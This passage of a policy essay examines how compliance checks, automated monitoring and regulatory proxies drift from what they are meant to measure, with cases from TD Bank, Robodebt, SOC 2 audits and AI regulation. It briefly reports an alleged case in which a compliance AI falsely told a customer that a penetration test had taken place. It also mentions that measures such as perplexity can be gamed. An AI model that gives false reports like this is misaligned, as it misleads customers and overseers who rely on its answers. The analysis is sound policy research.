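If Delve invented evidence, or accountants knowingly signed false results, that would be fraud rather than drift. DeepDelver's account of its own side doesn't describe meaning drift either, because the client's staff had not come to believe that the paperwork was security. They adopted policies they knew were inaccurate because they had no time to rewrite them, and they kept quiet when the software gave a customer false answers about the client's security.

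Customers often send suppliers long security questionnaires, and Delve's AI answered about 70% of the questions in one of them. DeepDelver alleges that the AI drew on the template policies and so reported a 200-hour penetration test, in which experts try to break into a system, when no such test had taken place. Kaushik cites the 70% figure as evidence that the AI works, but it measures how many questions the AI answered, not how many it answered correctly. If DeepDelver is right, this is a real example of an AI system treating a written policy as proof of what a company does.

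Drift is more likely when nobody is lying. An accountant new to a platform might check its data against the supplier's systems, find no errors for two years and then stop checking. Staff who join later might then learn to treat reading the dashboard as the test. The AICPA's warnings about overreliance suggest that it sees this happening, but they don't show how often, or whether accountants were more careful before they used platforms. To help answer this, researchers could use peer review files to compare reviewers' findings at the same firms before and after they adopted a platform, and at similar firms that never did.

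The AICPA has so far resisted the narrower idea of an examination. Vendors here have much the same role as the professionals in Edelman's theory. Unlike the deferential judges she studied, however, the AICPA treats identical tests as a reason to think the accountant has not done the job. This is evidence against official drift, although the AICPA is a professional body, not a regulator or court. Its response was also slow, with the stricter review guidance coming more than three years after the first warning.

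The AICPA has little power over the customers the reports are written for. DeepDelver writes that quite a few large companies never looked at the client's report and just ticked an internal box. Others asked for the penetration test and the risk assessment, and the client lost several deals because it could not satisfy them in time. Those customers gave the client a reason to do the real work, which it tried to do outside the platform.

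## Banks and early regulatory technology

Finance has the longest record of automated compliance. Large banks handle too many payments for people to read them all, so they have long used software to flag possible money laundering. Unlike the truck drivers and Ecuadorian companies in the natural experiments, a bank largely designs this check itself, so it can reduce its workload by narrowing what the software is set to flag.

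### How software looks for money laundering

In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to help the government detect financial crime. According to FinCEN (2026), the Treasury bureau that administers the Act, a 1992 amendment listed what are often called the "four pillars" of a bank's program: internal policies and controls, a compliance officer, staff training and independent testing. An examiner can easily confirm that a bank has all four, but that doesn't show whether the program catches criminals.

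Banks' reporting duties include both a rule and a standard. A bank must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, which a program can find by adding up deposits. It must also report transactions of at least $5,000 if it has reason to suspect that they involve criminal money, are designed to evade the reporting rules, or have no apparent lawful purpose. Suspicion takes judgment, so banks approximate it with "scenarios," patterns that software can search for.

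One scenario might raise an alert when a personal account receives at least two transfers totaling $10,000 or more within five business days. An investigator then looks at the customer's history and business. If there is an innocent explanation, such as the customer having just sold a car, the investigator closes the alert. Otherwise the bank files a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, generally within 30 days of detecting the facts that prompted it. Employees can also refer customers to the investigators without an alert.

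Lower thresholds catch more criminals but also raise more false alarms, and each alarm takes up an investigator's time. A bank that wants to spend less on investigators can raise the thresholds or leave out a type of payment. The software produces no alerts for payments it doesn't examine, so the queue of alerts can be short because the bank is checking very little.

### What TD Bank left out

In October 2024, TD Bank agreed to pay $3.1 billion to settle anti-money-laundering (AML) allegations by four US agencies, according to ABA Banking Journal's *TD Bank agrees to pay $3.1 billion to resolve AML allegations* (2024). The bank pleaded guilty in the criminal case. According to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*, the bank did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, from January 2018 to April 2024. Its automated system excluded most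 checks and all domestic automated clearinghouse (ACH) transfers, which Americans use for salaries and bills.

FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) describes in detail how this happened. TD Bank admitted the facts in its plea agreements but neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's findings. When the bank installed its monitoring system in 2008, it used some of the vendor's standard scenarios without considering whether they suited its products and risks. Employees proposed a scenario for domestic ACH transfers in 2012, but a senior manager rejected it.

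TD Bank could truthfully report that it monitored the payment service Zelle while checking almost nothing. It launched Zelle for personal accounts in 2017 and later added it to scenarios designed for wire transfers, including the one with a $10,000 threshold over five business days. But Zelle limited transfers to $2,500 a day and $10,000 in any 30 days. A customer sending money to one account would have had to use a month's allowance within a week to raise an alert. The bank expected these scenarios to produce fewer than ten alerts a month. It repeatedly cited them to at least one regulator as examples of Zelle monitoring, without mentioning the thresholds.

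TD Bank employees noticed some of what its software missed. In 2021 one of them referred customers whose activity suggested human trafficking but had not triggered an automated alert. An investigator found that many of the accounts used Zelle or similar services. The bank introduced a monitoring scenario for frequent Zelle payments in February 2023, more than two years after staff had requested it.

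Managers also resisted changes that would create more work. After auditors found that the software did not cover every country the bank considered high-risk, senior managers approved only changes that "would have no impact or lower the volume of false positives". Staff could remove countries from the software's list but not add any. Updating the list for cash machine withdrawals would have increased monthly alerts by more than 250%. In 2021, managers described new scenarios as "regrettable spend" unless they were absolutely required.

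The Department of Justice found that TD Bank added no scenarios from 2014 through 2022, while FinCEN found that it added a dozen from 2013 to 2015. Both findings can be true only if the bank added all twelve in 2013. The two agencies agree that the program then changed far too little as the bank's products and risks changed.

### Drift, cost-cutting or neglect

The TD Bank case looks mostly like deliberate cost-cutting, with a good deal of neglect. The Department of Justice called the exclusion of these payments intentional. FinCEN found that the bank knowingly spent about a tenth as much as its peers on preventing money laundering. Senior compliance staff listed developing the program within a "flat cost paradigm" among their accomplishments. The bank had known since at least 2012 that it monitored virtually no domestic ACH transfers, so it did not drift away from a better earlier practice.

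Neglect explains some gaps better than cost does. In 2011 managers paused a monitoring scenario that flagged large cash deposits into business accounts, supposedly for a short time, and it stayed off for at least a decade. Had it been on, the software would have raised more than 150 alerts about one group of customers who claimed to trade in precious metals.

Other parts of the case resemble drift. When the bank tested its scenarios, it focused on reducing false alarms and on the share of alerts that led to reports. Both figures can improve when the software no longer screens for crimes that are hard to recognize. Managers also tracked the backlog of alerts on a red-or-green chart. Extra staff and other changes turned it green in 2020, but most of the bank's transaction volume still never reached the alert queue.

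The case also shows signs of meaning drift. An internal review in 2017 correctly recorded that the bank did not monitor domestic ACH transfers. Later reviews recorded ACH as covered, although the software monitored only international transfers. Nobody tested which payments the software examined, so a manager who read only the later reviews could sincerely have believed that it covered ACH. In some branches, compliance staff told employees to stop sending repeated referrals about the same suspicious activity, and some employees concluded that compliance considered the activity acceptable.

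TD Bank's case shows that a bank can run monitoring software for years without its managers or regulators knowing how little the software covers. These examples are not evidence that automation made the bank's compliance worse, because without software, people would have had to find suspicious payments among trillions of dollars of transactions, and the bank was already unwilling to hire enough investigators.

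In 2023 TD Bank compared its old software with a replacement and found that the new one would monitor roughly $1 trillion more in wire transfers over five and a half months. The bank estimated that it would need almost three times as many compliance staff to handle the alerts. Executives saw at least four presentations on the difference but took no action until a regulator learned of it. Other banks could look for similar gaps in monitoring by having investigators examine a random sample of payments that raised no alert.

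### When banks report too much

According to FinCEN, TD Bank failed to file reports on about $1.5 billion of suspicious transactions. Large penalties for such failures can also make other banks report too much, a problem the economist Előd Takáts called "crying wolf" in a model published in 2011. In his model, very large fines for failing to report money laundering lead banks to report transactions that they barely suspect, and investigators then have trouble telling which reports matter.

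In a simplified version of the argument, a bank has 100 transactions with a 50% chance of being money laundering, 1,000 with a 5% chance and 100,000 with a 0.2% chance. Filing a report costs $50, and the bank files one whenever the chance of laundering multiplied by the expected fine exceeds that cost. Investigators can follow up 500 reports and choose them at random because all reports look alike.

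| Expected fine for each laundering transaction missed | Reports | Laundering transactions reported | Laundering transactions investigators find |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $500 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| $5,000 | 1,100 | 100 | 45 |
| $50,000 | 101,100 | 300 | 1 or 2 |

The largest fine produces the most complete reporting but almost no useful investigations. Regulators who judged the bank by whether it had reported every laundering transaction would rate it highest in the last row. Filing reports is a proxy for helping investigators, and past a certain point, filing more reports helps them less.

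Reducing fines alone could produce more cases like TD Bank, because fines also give banks a reason to monitor transactions. Takáts therefore suggested also charging banks a fee for each report. In the example, a $450 fee would raise the cost of a report to $500. With an expected fine of $5,000, the bank would then report only the 100 most suspicious transactions, and investigators would find 50 cases instead of 45.

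The model assumes that investigators cannot sort the reports. If they could rank them perfectly, they would follow up the 100 most suspicious transactions and 400 from the middle group, and would find about 70 cases whether the bank filed 1,100 reports or 101,100. Better search software could therefore make heavy reporting much less harmful than it was when Takáts wrote.

Evidence on the usefulness of suspicious activity reports is mixed. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year. In a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, 19 banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 reports. At the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of reports. This figure probably understates the reports' value, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without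 contacting the bank. The banks also had an interest in showing that the work was wasteful.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed staff at six law enforcement agencies, and more than 72% said they had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in investigations from 2015 through 2018. Reports can also be more useful together. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), FinCEN used 33,904 reports to identify about $12.7 billion in activity linked to suspected digital asset investment scams. One victim's payment might have looked unremarkable until FinCEN compared it with thousands of others. This evidence doesn't show how many reports banks would file if they feared penalties less.

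### From program requirements to effectiveness

US authorities have been trying for several years to get banks to focus on results. In September 2020, FinCEN asked for comments on how to define an effective program, and Congress passed reforms soon afterwards. FinCEN proposed new program rules in July 2024 but replaced that proposal in April 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that Washington had asked banks to "measure success by the volume of paperwork", as Consumer Finance Monitor's *FinCEN's Proposed Rule to Reform Financial Institution AML/CFT* (2026) reports.

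FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the aim of the new proposal as effectiveness rather than "mere technical compliance". Banks would give more attention to riskier customers and less to others. The proposal distinguishes establishing a program (designing it and keeping it up to date) from maintaining it (carrying it out). If a bank had properly established its program, FinCEN generally would not take enforcement action unless the bank had a significant or systemic failure to maintain it.

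In Takáts's model, this would reduce the expected fine for missing a single suspicious transaction and so give banks less reason to file defensive reports. It would still allow penalties for failures as large as TD Bank's. But regulators would have to recognize a systemic failure in time, and TD Bank's gaps lasted for more than a decade.

FinCEN wants independent tests to use objective criteria and focus on effectiveness, without auditors substituting their own subjective judgment for the bank's. This could help or hurt. An auditor could still object to the Zelle scenario by comparing its threshold with Zelle's payment limits. Objecting that a bank had underestimated a new type of crime might be harder, because that takes judgment. If auditors avoided such questions, a rule meant to promote effectiveness could push them back toward whatever is easy to check.

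The practical change may be smaller than FinCEN suggests. Subject to Inquiry's *Old Wine New Bottles* (2026) points out that many core elements of the proposal reflect longstanding legal requirements and supervisory expectations. For example, the proposal keeps the four pillars.

The reform is also unfinished, so nobody can yet measure whether the new program rules change what banks do. The Federal Reserve issued a matching proposal in July 2026, and Morrison Foerster still described the agencies' program rules as proposals on October 26. FinCEN has proposed giving banks 12 months to implement its rule once it is final, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026). On November 17, FinCEN issued a separate proposal on how banks check their customers, which the FDIC, a federal bank regulator, welcomed (FDIC, 2026).

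### Turning reporting rules into code

British regulators tried to make it less burdensome for banks to send supervisors regular data about their business. In November 2017, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England held a two-week event at which participants turned a reporting requirement into a form that computers could read and execute. They then ran the Digital Regulatory Reporting pilots with several large banks. The regulators hoped that a bank could eventually run official code on its own records to produce the report automatically.

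The participants first had to agree on what the written rules meant. If a mortgage report asks for the borrower's income, for example, one bank might record only basic salary, while another adds bonuses or a partner's earnings. Staff who complete the report by hand can make these choices without writing them down, but code needs an explicit definition. If the regulator writes that definition, every bank has to follow the same interpretation.

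Specialists from the regulators and the banks worked on these questions together. This addresses part of Bamberger's concern that private programmers interpret the law where regulators can't see them. But the large banks in a pilot may define a term in a way that suits their own records and is expensive for a small lender. The pilots did not give the code legal force, so the written rules remained authoritative.

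Guitton and colleagues suggest a way to make such choices more openly. Several people with different roles independently mark the vague parts of a rule and write down how they understand them. They then try to agree on an interpretation in language that both lawyers and laypeople can follow. If they fail, the software should apply all the proposed interpretations and tell users that more than one is possible. For the mortgage report, it could calculate income with and without bonuses, and the regulator could see whether the choice matters.

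The pilots never became a national reporting system. Banks store similar information in different forms, so shared code is useful only after each bank has matched its records to shared definitions. This takes a large investment, and the benefits were uncertain. After the second phase, the regulators moved the work into a broader program to improve data collection, which focused more on common data standards and clearer instructions.

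The pilots therefore provide little evidence about drift, since no bank relied on the code long enough to change its behavior. But they do suggest that writing rules as code can improve compliance by exposing existing disagreements. For example, two banks that both believed they were reporting income correctly might learn that their figures were not comparable.

### AI agents for alerts and rules

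In a 2024 survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of respondents already used AI. They described 55% of their AI uses as having some automated decision-making, but only 2% as fully autonomous. The survey covered every kind of AI, from fraud detection to customer service, and most compliance agents are newer than the survey, so it is a poor guide to how many banks let agents handle alerts today.

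Vendors now sell agents for this work. In July 2025 Nasdaq Verafin, which sells banks software to fight financial crime, announced agents that review alerts about sanctioned people and gather information on high-risk customers. It reported that early users had cut the work of reviewing sanctions alerts by more than 80%. Other companies, including Norm Ai, sell agents that interpret rules.

The reduction in work matters because alerts were expensive for TD Bank. If an agent could review them cheaply and well, a bank would have less reason to keep thresholds high or reject new scenarios. This is a favorable case for Ohm's argument. HSBC and Google reported a similar benefit from machine learning in 2023, saying their system found two to four times as much suspicious activity as the old one while raising 60% fewer alerts.

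In Takáts's model, if agents cut the cost of a report from $50 to $5, the effect on the bank is the same as a tenfold increase in fines. With an expected fine of $5,000, the bank would file 101,100 reports instead of 1,100, moving from the third row of the table to the last. The extra reports would be less of a problem if the agents also gave investigators reliable estimates of how suspicious each transaction was.

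A bank also needs to know how often its agent is wrong, which can't be worked out from the share of work saved. In the 2018 study, banks filed about one report for every 25 alerts. If each report came from a single alert, an agent that closed every alert without reading it would agree with the banks' staff 96% of the time. Staff decisions can also be a poor standard. TD Bank employees complained that contractors hired to clear its backlog did "sub-par, shoddy, and incompetent work", and an agent trained on the contractors' decisions could repeat their mistakes.

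Most published results on these products come from banks or vendors. The more independent *ReguSim* experiment found that language models detected less market manipulation once researchers removed revealing names. Bank regulators could run a similar test by giving an agent old cases with known outcomes, changing the customers' names and descriptions but not the payments. They could also ask experienced investigators to reexamine a random sample of the alerts the agent had closed.

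Such tests would become more important if FinCEN adopted its proposal. When deciding whether to act against a bank, FinCEN's director would consider whether the bank uses innovative tools, such as AI, that demonstrate its program's effectiveness. This would be one of several factors, so it would protect banks much less than a safe harbor. But a bank could cite an impressive AI agent as evidence of effectiveness even if nobody had measured what the agent missed. Krawiec made a similar point about banks that assessed their own operational risk.

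### Agents that must follow a process

Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev's *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (June 2026) proposes giving AI agents less freedom to choose their next step. Developers usually describe a procedure in an agent's instructions and rely on the agent to follow it. Under the proposal, a formal model of the process would determine which steps the agent can take at each point. The language model would do the work within a step, such as reading documents, but could not skip the step or move to another on its own.

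In their example, a drug factory finds a contaminated raw material, and the process model requires the problem to be classified as minor, major or critical. The language model classifies it based on the evidence. Another program checks that the answer has the right form and that a critical classification leads to the required notice to regulators. If the answer fails this check, the program sends back a description of the error and prompts the language model to try again. The process can also bar whoever carried out the investigation from approving a remedy.

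Rombach and colleagues argue that this design would make wrong sequences, missing approvals and skipped steps impossible, as long as the process model correctly reflects the rules. It would not guarantee correct judgments. The agent could classify a critical contamination as minor, and the process would continue in the correct order without notifying anyone. A program can check that the answer is one of three permitted words, but it can't formally prove that a remedy addresses the real cause. Rombach and colleagues would use separate safeguards to look for such mistakes and send cases to a person when the agent is too uncertain.

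In a bank, the same design could ensure that an agent reviews every alert, records its reasons and gets approval before closing a serious case. That would be better than a system in which alerts wait for months or disappear. The records would also help an auditor reconstruct who decided what. But some banks may not have a process model complete enough to use, and Rombach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown their approach to be practical.

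The design alone would not have corrected TD Bank's largest failure. Domestic ACH transfers raised no alerts, so an agent that followed every step of the alert process would never have seen them. The bank would also have needed a process that regularly compared all its payment types with those the software monitored, and someone with the authority to add the missing ones.

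## Whether regulators adopt the machine's version of a rule

FinCEN penalized TD Bank for relying on software that left out most of its payments. A regulator may find such a gap harder to see when it runs the software itself, or when the law it enforces prescribes the measure. Officials might adopt the machine's version of a rule when an agency automates a simplified rule, a legislature writes a computable measure into law, a law protects companies that pass a check, or a regulator has AI agents judge companies. So far, only the first has clearly led to this, in an Australian welfare scheme that ended in court.

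### Robodebt

Australia pays unemployment benefit every two weeks, and the amount depends on what a person earned in that fortnight. In 2015 the Department of Human Services began testing software that checked the income people had reported against tax records. The next year it expanded the scheme, which Australians called Robodebt. The tax records often showed only what an employer had paid over a whole year. If the figures disagreed and the person didn't supply old payslips or bank records, the software spread the employer's total evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt.

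Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, A$26,000 in total, and then loses the job. For the other 13 fortnights of the year, the person truthfully reports no income and receives a benefit. In this simplified example, the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
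| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | A$550 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | None claimed | A$100 |
| Alleged overpayment | None | A$450 |

The alleged debt is A$5,850, although the person owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns A$1,000 every fortnight. But people claim unemployment benefit mostly when they earn little, so averaging tends to assign income they earned at other times to the fortnights when they were claiming. The errors are mostly in one direction, as with the employer in Morse's example whose staff are never late.

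Before Robodebt, the department had used averaging in some manual reviews. Robodebt made it the default whenever people didn't supply better evidence, and made them responsible for finding that evidence. Reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

Officials were warned early that this might be illegal. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not fit the legislation, which based benefits on actual fortnightly income. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that an averaged figure could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. That year the Commonwealth Ombudsman criticized how the department treated people but accepted that the debts were accurate, given the information the department held. The royal commission into Robodebt later found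 that officials had misled the Ombudsman.

In November 2019 the government conceded a case brought by Deanna Amato, whom it had pursued for a debt. The Federal Court declared the debt invalid because averaged income could not support the conclusion that she had been overpaid. The government stopped relying on averaging alone that month and promised refunds the next year. When the court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion or more, claimed from some 433,000 people. In its 2023 report, the royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

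This was official drift, and the court reversed it. The law had not changed, but for about four years an agency treated a computable figure as proof of something the figure could not show. The government expected large savings and some officials knew of the legal doubts, so this was not an innocent misunderstanding. The software mainly added scale. Staff could have averaged incomes by hand, but not for hundreds of thousands of people so cheaply.

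Robodebt used simple arithmetic. An AI agent with the right powers could have asked employers for fortnightly payroll records, but that would have helped only if the department had wanted the agent to look for them.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City openly adopted a computable measure through legislation. Its Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates.

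The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. An impact ratio is the tool's selection rate for one group divided by its highest selection rate for any group. If it selects 20% of men and 15% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of a selection rate.

The city didn't set a minimum ratio for tools, but many people compare the results with the four-fifths rule from federal guidelines issued in 1978. Under that rule, enforcement agencies generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method harmed a group. Smaller differences could also matter under the guidelines, and larger ones might not, particularly when the numbers were small.

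Suppose 100,000 men and 100,000 women apply to a large company, and its software selects 20% of the men and 17% of the women. The ratio of 0.85 passes the four-fifths rule, but the gap of 3,000 people is almost certainly not due to chance. At a small company with ten applicants of each sex, selecting four men and three women gives a ratio of 0.75. That fails the rule, but selecting one more woman would remove the gap.

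Courts also consider factors that selection rates don't measure. If applicants show that a hiring method disproportionately excludes a group, the employer can defend it as related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicants can still win by showing that the employer refused to use an equally good method that discriminates less. Watkins, McKenna and Chen argue in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) that researchers and developers who built the rule into fairness software mistook a rule of thumb for this legal test. That is a form of meaning drift, though among toolmakers rather than regulators.

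An impact ratio can also hide discrimination when it combines data from different workplaces. The city lets an employer rely on an audit that uses several employers' data if the employer contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose one employer's software selects 40% of men and 20% of women, while another's selects 20% of men and 40% of women. With equal numbers of applicants, the combined ratio is a perfect 1, although each employer's ratio is 0.5.

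Few employers have published any ratio. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because some didn't use such software and others could decide that theirs fell outside the city's definition, which covers a tool only if its output is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor or can overrule human judgment. An employer whose recruiters consider the score alongside other information may therefore conclude that it needs no audit.

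Publishing a low ratio could also help someone sue the employer, while the fine for a first violation is at most $500, so an employer with bad results has a reason not to publish them. The New York State Comptroller's 2025 audit of the law's enforcement suggests the risk of getting caught was also small. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases in the same companies.

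Official drift under this law is still a prediction. The city chose the measure after public debate, and a good ratio does not protect an employer from a discrimination suit. A federal court in California has let plaintiffs pursue claims that screening tools made by the software company Workday discriminate by age, which New York's audits don't measure. It is also not yet clear whether employers under the law neglect other kinds of fairness to improve their ratios, because so few seem to publish them.

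### European presumptions

The EU's AI Act gives companies a stronger reason to pass a check, because doing so can earn them legal protection. European standards bodies write technical standards at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's official journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that much of the real rulemaking would therefore happen in these bodies, where companies have more experience and resources than consumer groups.

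The Act also contains a narrower presumption about data. If a company trains and tests its recruitment software on data that reflects the place and setting where employers will use it, the law presumes that the software meets the one paragraph of Article 10 that requires data to suit the setting of use. The company must still deal with errors and bias under the rest of the article.

Makers of general-purpose models can instead rely on an approved code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a standard is available, but following a code does not create the legal presumption of compliance that following a standard does. National authorities can also require changes to a high-risk system that fully complies with the Act if it still endangers people's health, safety or rights. The Act therefore treats meeting its standards as very strong evidence of compliance, but companies may still have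 to do more.

European regulation of medical devices shows how much can depend on that difference. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty under the law to inspect products or make surprise visits, although they had to act on evidence of a problem. The EU had already introduced unannounced inspections in 2013. That change shows that European regulators can add checks when a certificate proves inadequate, although the case involved fraud rather than drift.

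The AI Act's high-risk duties for uses such as recruitment don't begin until December 2027, so there is little evidence yet on how the Act's presumptions will work, and official drift under it is still a prediction. If it happens, regulators would probably stop asking about risks a standard leaves out and seldom use their power over compliant systems.

### Measuring how capable a model is

The AI Act also uses a proxy to decide which companies have extra duties. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computational operations. Lawmakers chose this proxy deliberately and allowed for errors in both directions. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

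A fixed number of training operations can indicate different things at different times. O'Keefe and Frazier note that in 2023, training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in several American proposals, cost roughly $100 million. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, the same training would cost about $25 million after five years, and smaller companies would reach the threshold. A vetoed California bill addressed the falling price by adding a minimum training cost of $100 million to the threshold. The number of operations used in initial training may also be a weaker measure of newer models that reason at length before answering, because they gain some of their ability afterward.

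In late 2026, two leading AI companies publicly disagreed about another proxy that no one had yet adopted. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text.

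To calculate perplexity, a tester takes the probability that the model gave to each word (or piece of a word) that actually came next. For *N* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, where *n* is the same number as *N*, perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

If a model gives the two words of a short text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is (1/16)^(−1/2), or 4, the same as if it had chosen among four equally likely words each time. Better predictions lower perplexity, so a limit would forbid models with perplexity below a certain level unless the developer had the required safeguards.

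Perplexity has advantages as a legal measure. It takes little computation, doesn't depend on a person's opinion of the answers, and tends to fall as developers train larger models on more text. But it measures how well a model predicts text, and two models with equal perplexity could differ greatly in their ability to break into a computer network.

On December 4, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate on measurement. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that relying on it would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. This would resemble the offense displacement among truck drivers, who made up for shorter hours by driving faster, because developers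 who could not improve a model's text prediction would improve its abilities another way.

OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors, so each may prefer a measure that restricts its own models less. But the exchange exposed the measure's weaknesses within five days, while it was still easy to change. No regulator had yet adopted perplexity as a limit, so this was a dispute over a possible proxy, not a case of drift.

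### Laws that wait for machines

O'Keefe and Frazier propose that some AI laws take effect only once automated compliance is available. They call this condition an automatability trigger. It is meant to keep lawmakers from imposing expensive duties too early, especially on small companies.

O'Keefe and Frazier's example is a law against exporting AI models without permission if they could help an untrained person create a dangerous pathogen. It would cover models that were trained with more than $10 million of computing and that, compared with using only the internet, raise the person's chance of success by 50% or cut the cost by 50%. Human experts now do much of the testing for these effects. The law would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test could identify the covered models with no more than 1% false positives and 1% false negatives. The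 test would have to cost at most $10,000 per model, be available to every affected company on fair terms, and produce a summary that people could review. O'Keefe and Frazier offer all these numbers only as illustrations.

The trigger has an advantage over Robodebt because someone would have to measure the check's errors before the government relied on it. The legal duty would also remain separate from the test. People would still need to review the results. If 10 of 1,000 models were dangerous, a test at the permitted error rates would usually catch all 10 but would also flag about 10 harmless ones.

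Triggers could cause compliance drift by determining which laws take effect. Suppose a legislature passes one law requiring companies to test models for dangerous biological knowledge and another requiring managers to listen when staff raise safety concerns. A machine may soon automate the first, but it may never be able to judge the second. If both laws had triggers that delayed them until a machine could check compliance, companies would have to obey only the one that a machine could check. O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest that people who want faster automated compliance should favor policies that are easier to automate. That could move the law toward what machines can check before any company or regulator applies it.

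They acknowledge other problems. Dangerous abilities could arrive before the automated test, so the law might take effect too late. Officials may struggle to predict how much companies would save. Someone could also use the pathogen test to train a more dangerous model by rewarding it for worse results.

### Rewards for using approved AI

The same paper proposes benefits for companies that properly use compliance software approved by a regulator. Inspectors might visit them less often. In an enforcement case, the law might presume they had complied unless the regulator proved otherwise. A statute might treat proper use as conclusive evidence of reasonable care, which would block negligence suits.

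The last benefit comes closest to official drift. A rebuttable presumption still lets a regulator show that a company with a good report had terrible security, but a conclusive one would prevent an injured customer from using the same evidence to prove negligence. Openly adopting either presumption would not itself be drift, but courts might later forget its limits, much as some judges in Edelman's studies accepted grievance procedures without asking whether they worked.

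O'Keefe and Frazier include safeguards. A company would lose protection if it gave the software incomplete or misleading information, or knowingly manipulated it. The software should resist manipulation, and regulators should be confident that using it achieves the safety results they want in practice. O'Keefe and Frazier would also prefer several approved vendors, so that no single one could charge too much.

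Two of these ideas, fewer inspections and competition among vendors, could weaken the safeguards. Regulators often learn from inspections that a company has misled its software, so inspecting less would make the presumption harder to rebut. Suppose 500 companies use an approved tool and it wrongly passes 10 of them. An agency that inspects a random 20% each year can expect to visit two of the 10. If it cuts inspections to 2%, it can expect to visit one of them only every five years. Vendors could also compete by offering easier passes as well as lower prices, a pressure that accountants complained about with SOC 2 reports.

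A regulator could deal with both problems by keeping some random inspections for every company and comparing vendors by what inspectors find. A vendor whose customers often failed these inspections would lose its approval. These proposals date from January 2026, and their effect on drift is only a prediction.

### Britain's financial regulator builds agents

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has a practical reason to automate because it already regulates about 35,500 firms and, PYMNTS reports, is preparing to supervise about 60,000 more businesses for money laundering. According to its plans for 2026/27, the FCA is developing an AI tool to speed up firms' applications for authorization to operate. After successful tests, it is starting to use generative AI to review documents that firms send to its authorization and supervision staff. It plans to test automated data feeds from firms,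 while keeping its own people "at the heart of decision-making".

The FCA's chief executive, Rathi (2026), said in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* that the regulator was exploring AI agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets. The FCA receives a billion rows of data a day, far more than its staff could read. An agent could search all of it for possible market abuse and send suspicious cases to a person.

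In July 2026 the FCA published the Mills Review, a report on how AI may change retail finance. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* describes the review's proposal for an "agentic supervisory model", in which the FCA's AI agents would sort firms' submissions and exchange information with firms' own agents. The review ranks AI systems on five levels, from a tool that a person operates to a system that acts while a person only watches the results. It recommends that the FCA stop short of the last level, so that its agents would at most prepare or begin actions that a person must authorize.

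These plans are moving ahead. Deloitte's *The future of AI regulation in UK financial services* reports that the FCA indicated it expects to move toward the new model. According to Curvestone's *What is the Mills Review?*, the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, said in October that the regulator was starting work immediately on six of the review's seven recommendations.

Human approval protects against drift only in the cases that reach a human. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 submissions and sends 50 to a supervisor, who decides each one carefully. The supervisor makes every decision to act, but the agent has in effect decided that no one will act on the other 950. Staff could check a random sample of those, as with banks' alerts.

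People may also approve an agent's recommendations without much thought. ACUS (2024), a US federal body that studies how agencies work, warned in a report on AI in regulatory enforcement that human review of automated decisions is not always meaningful. According to Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), the Mills Review raises the related question of whether reviewers have the information they need to challenge an AI system. A supervisor who has to approve 100 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each.

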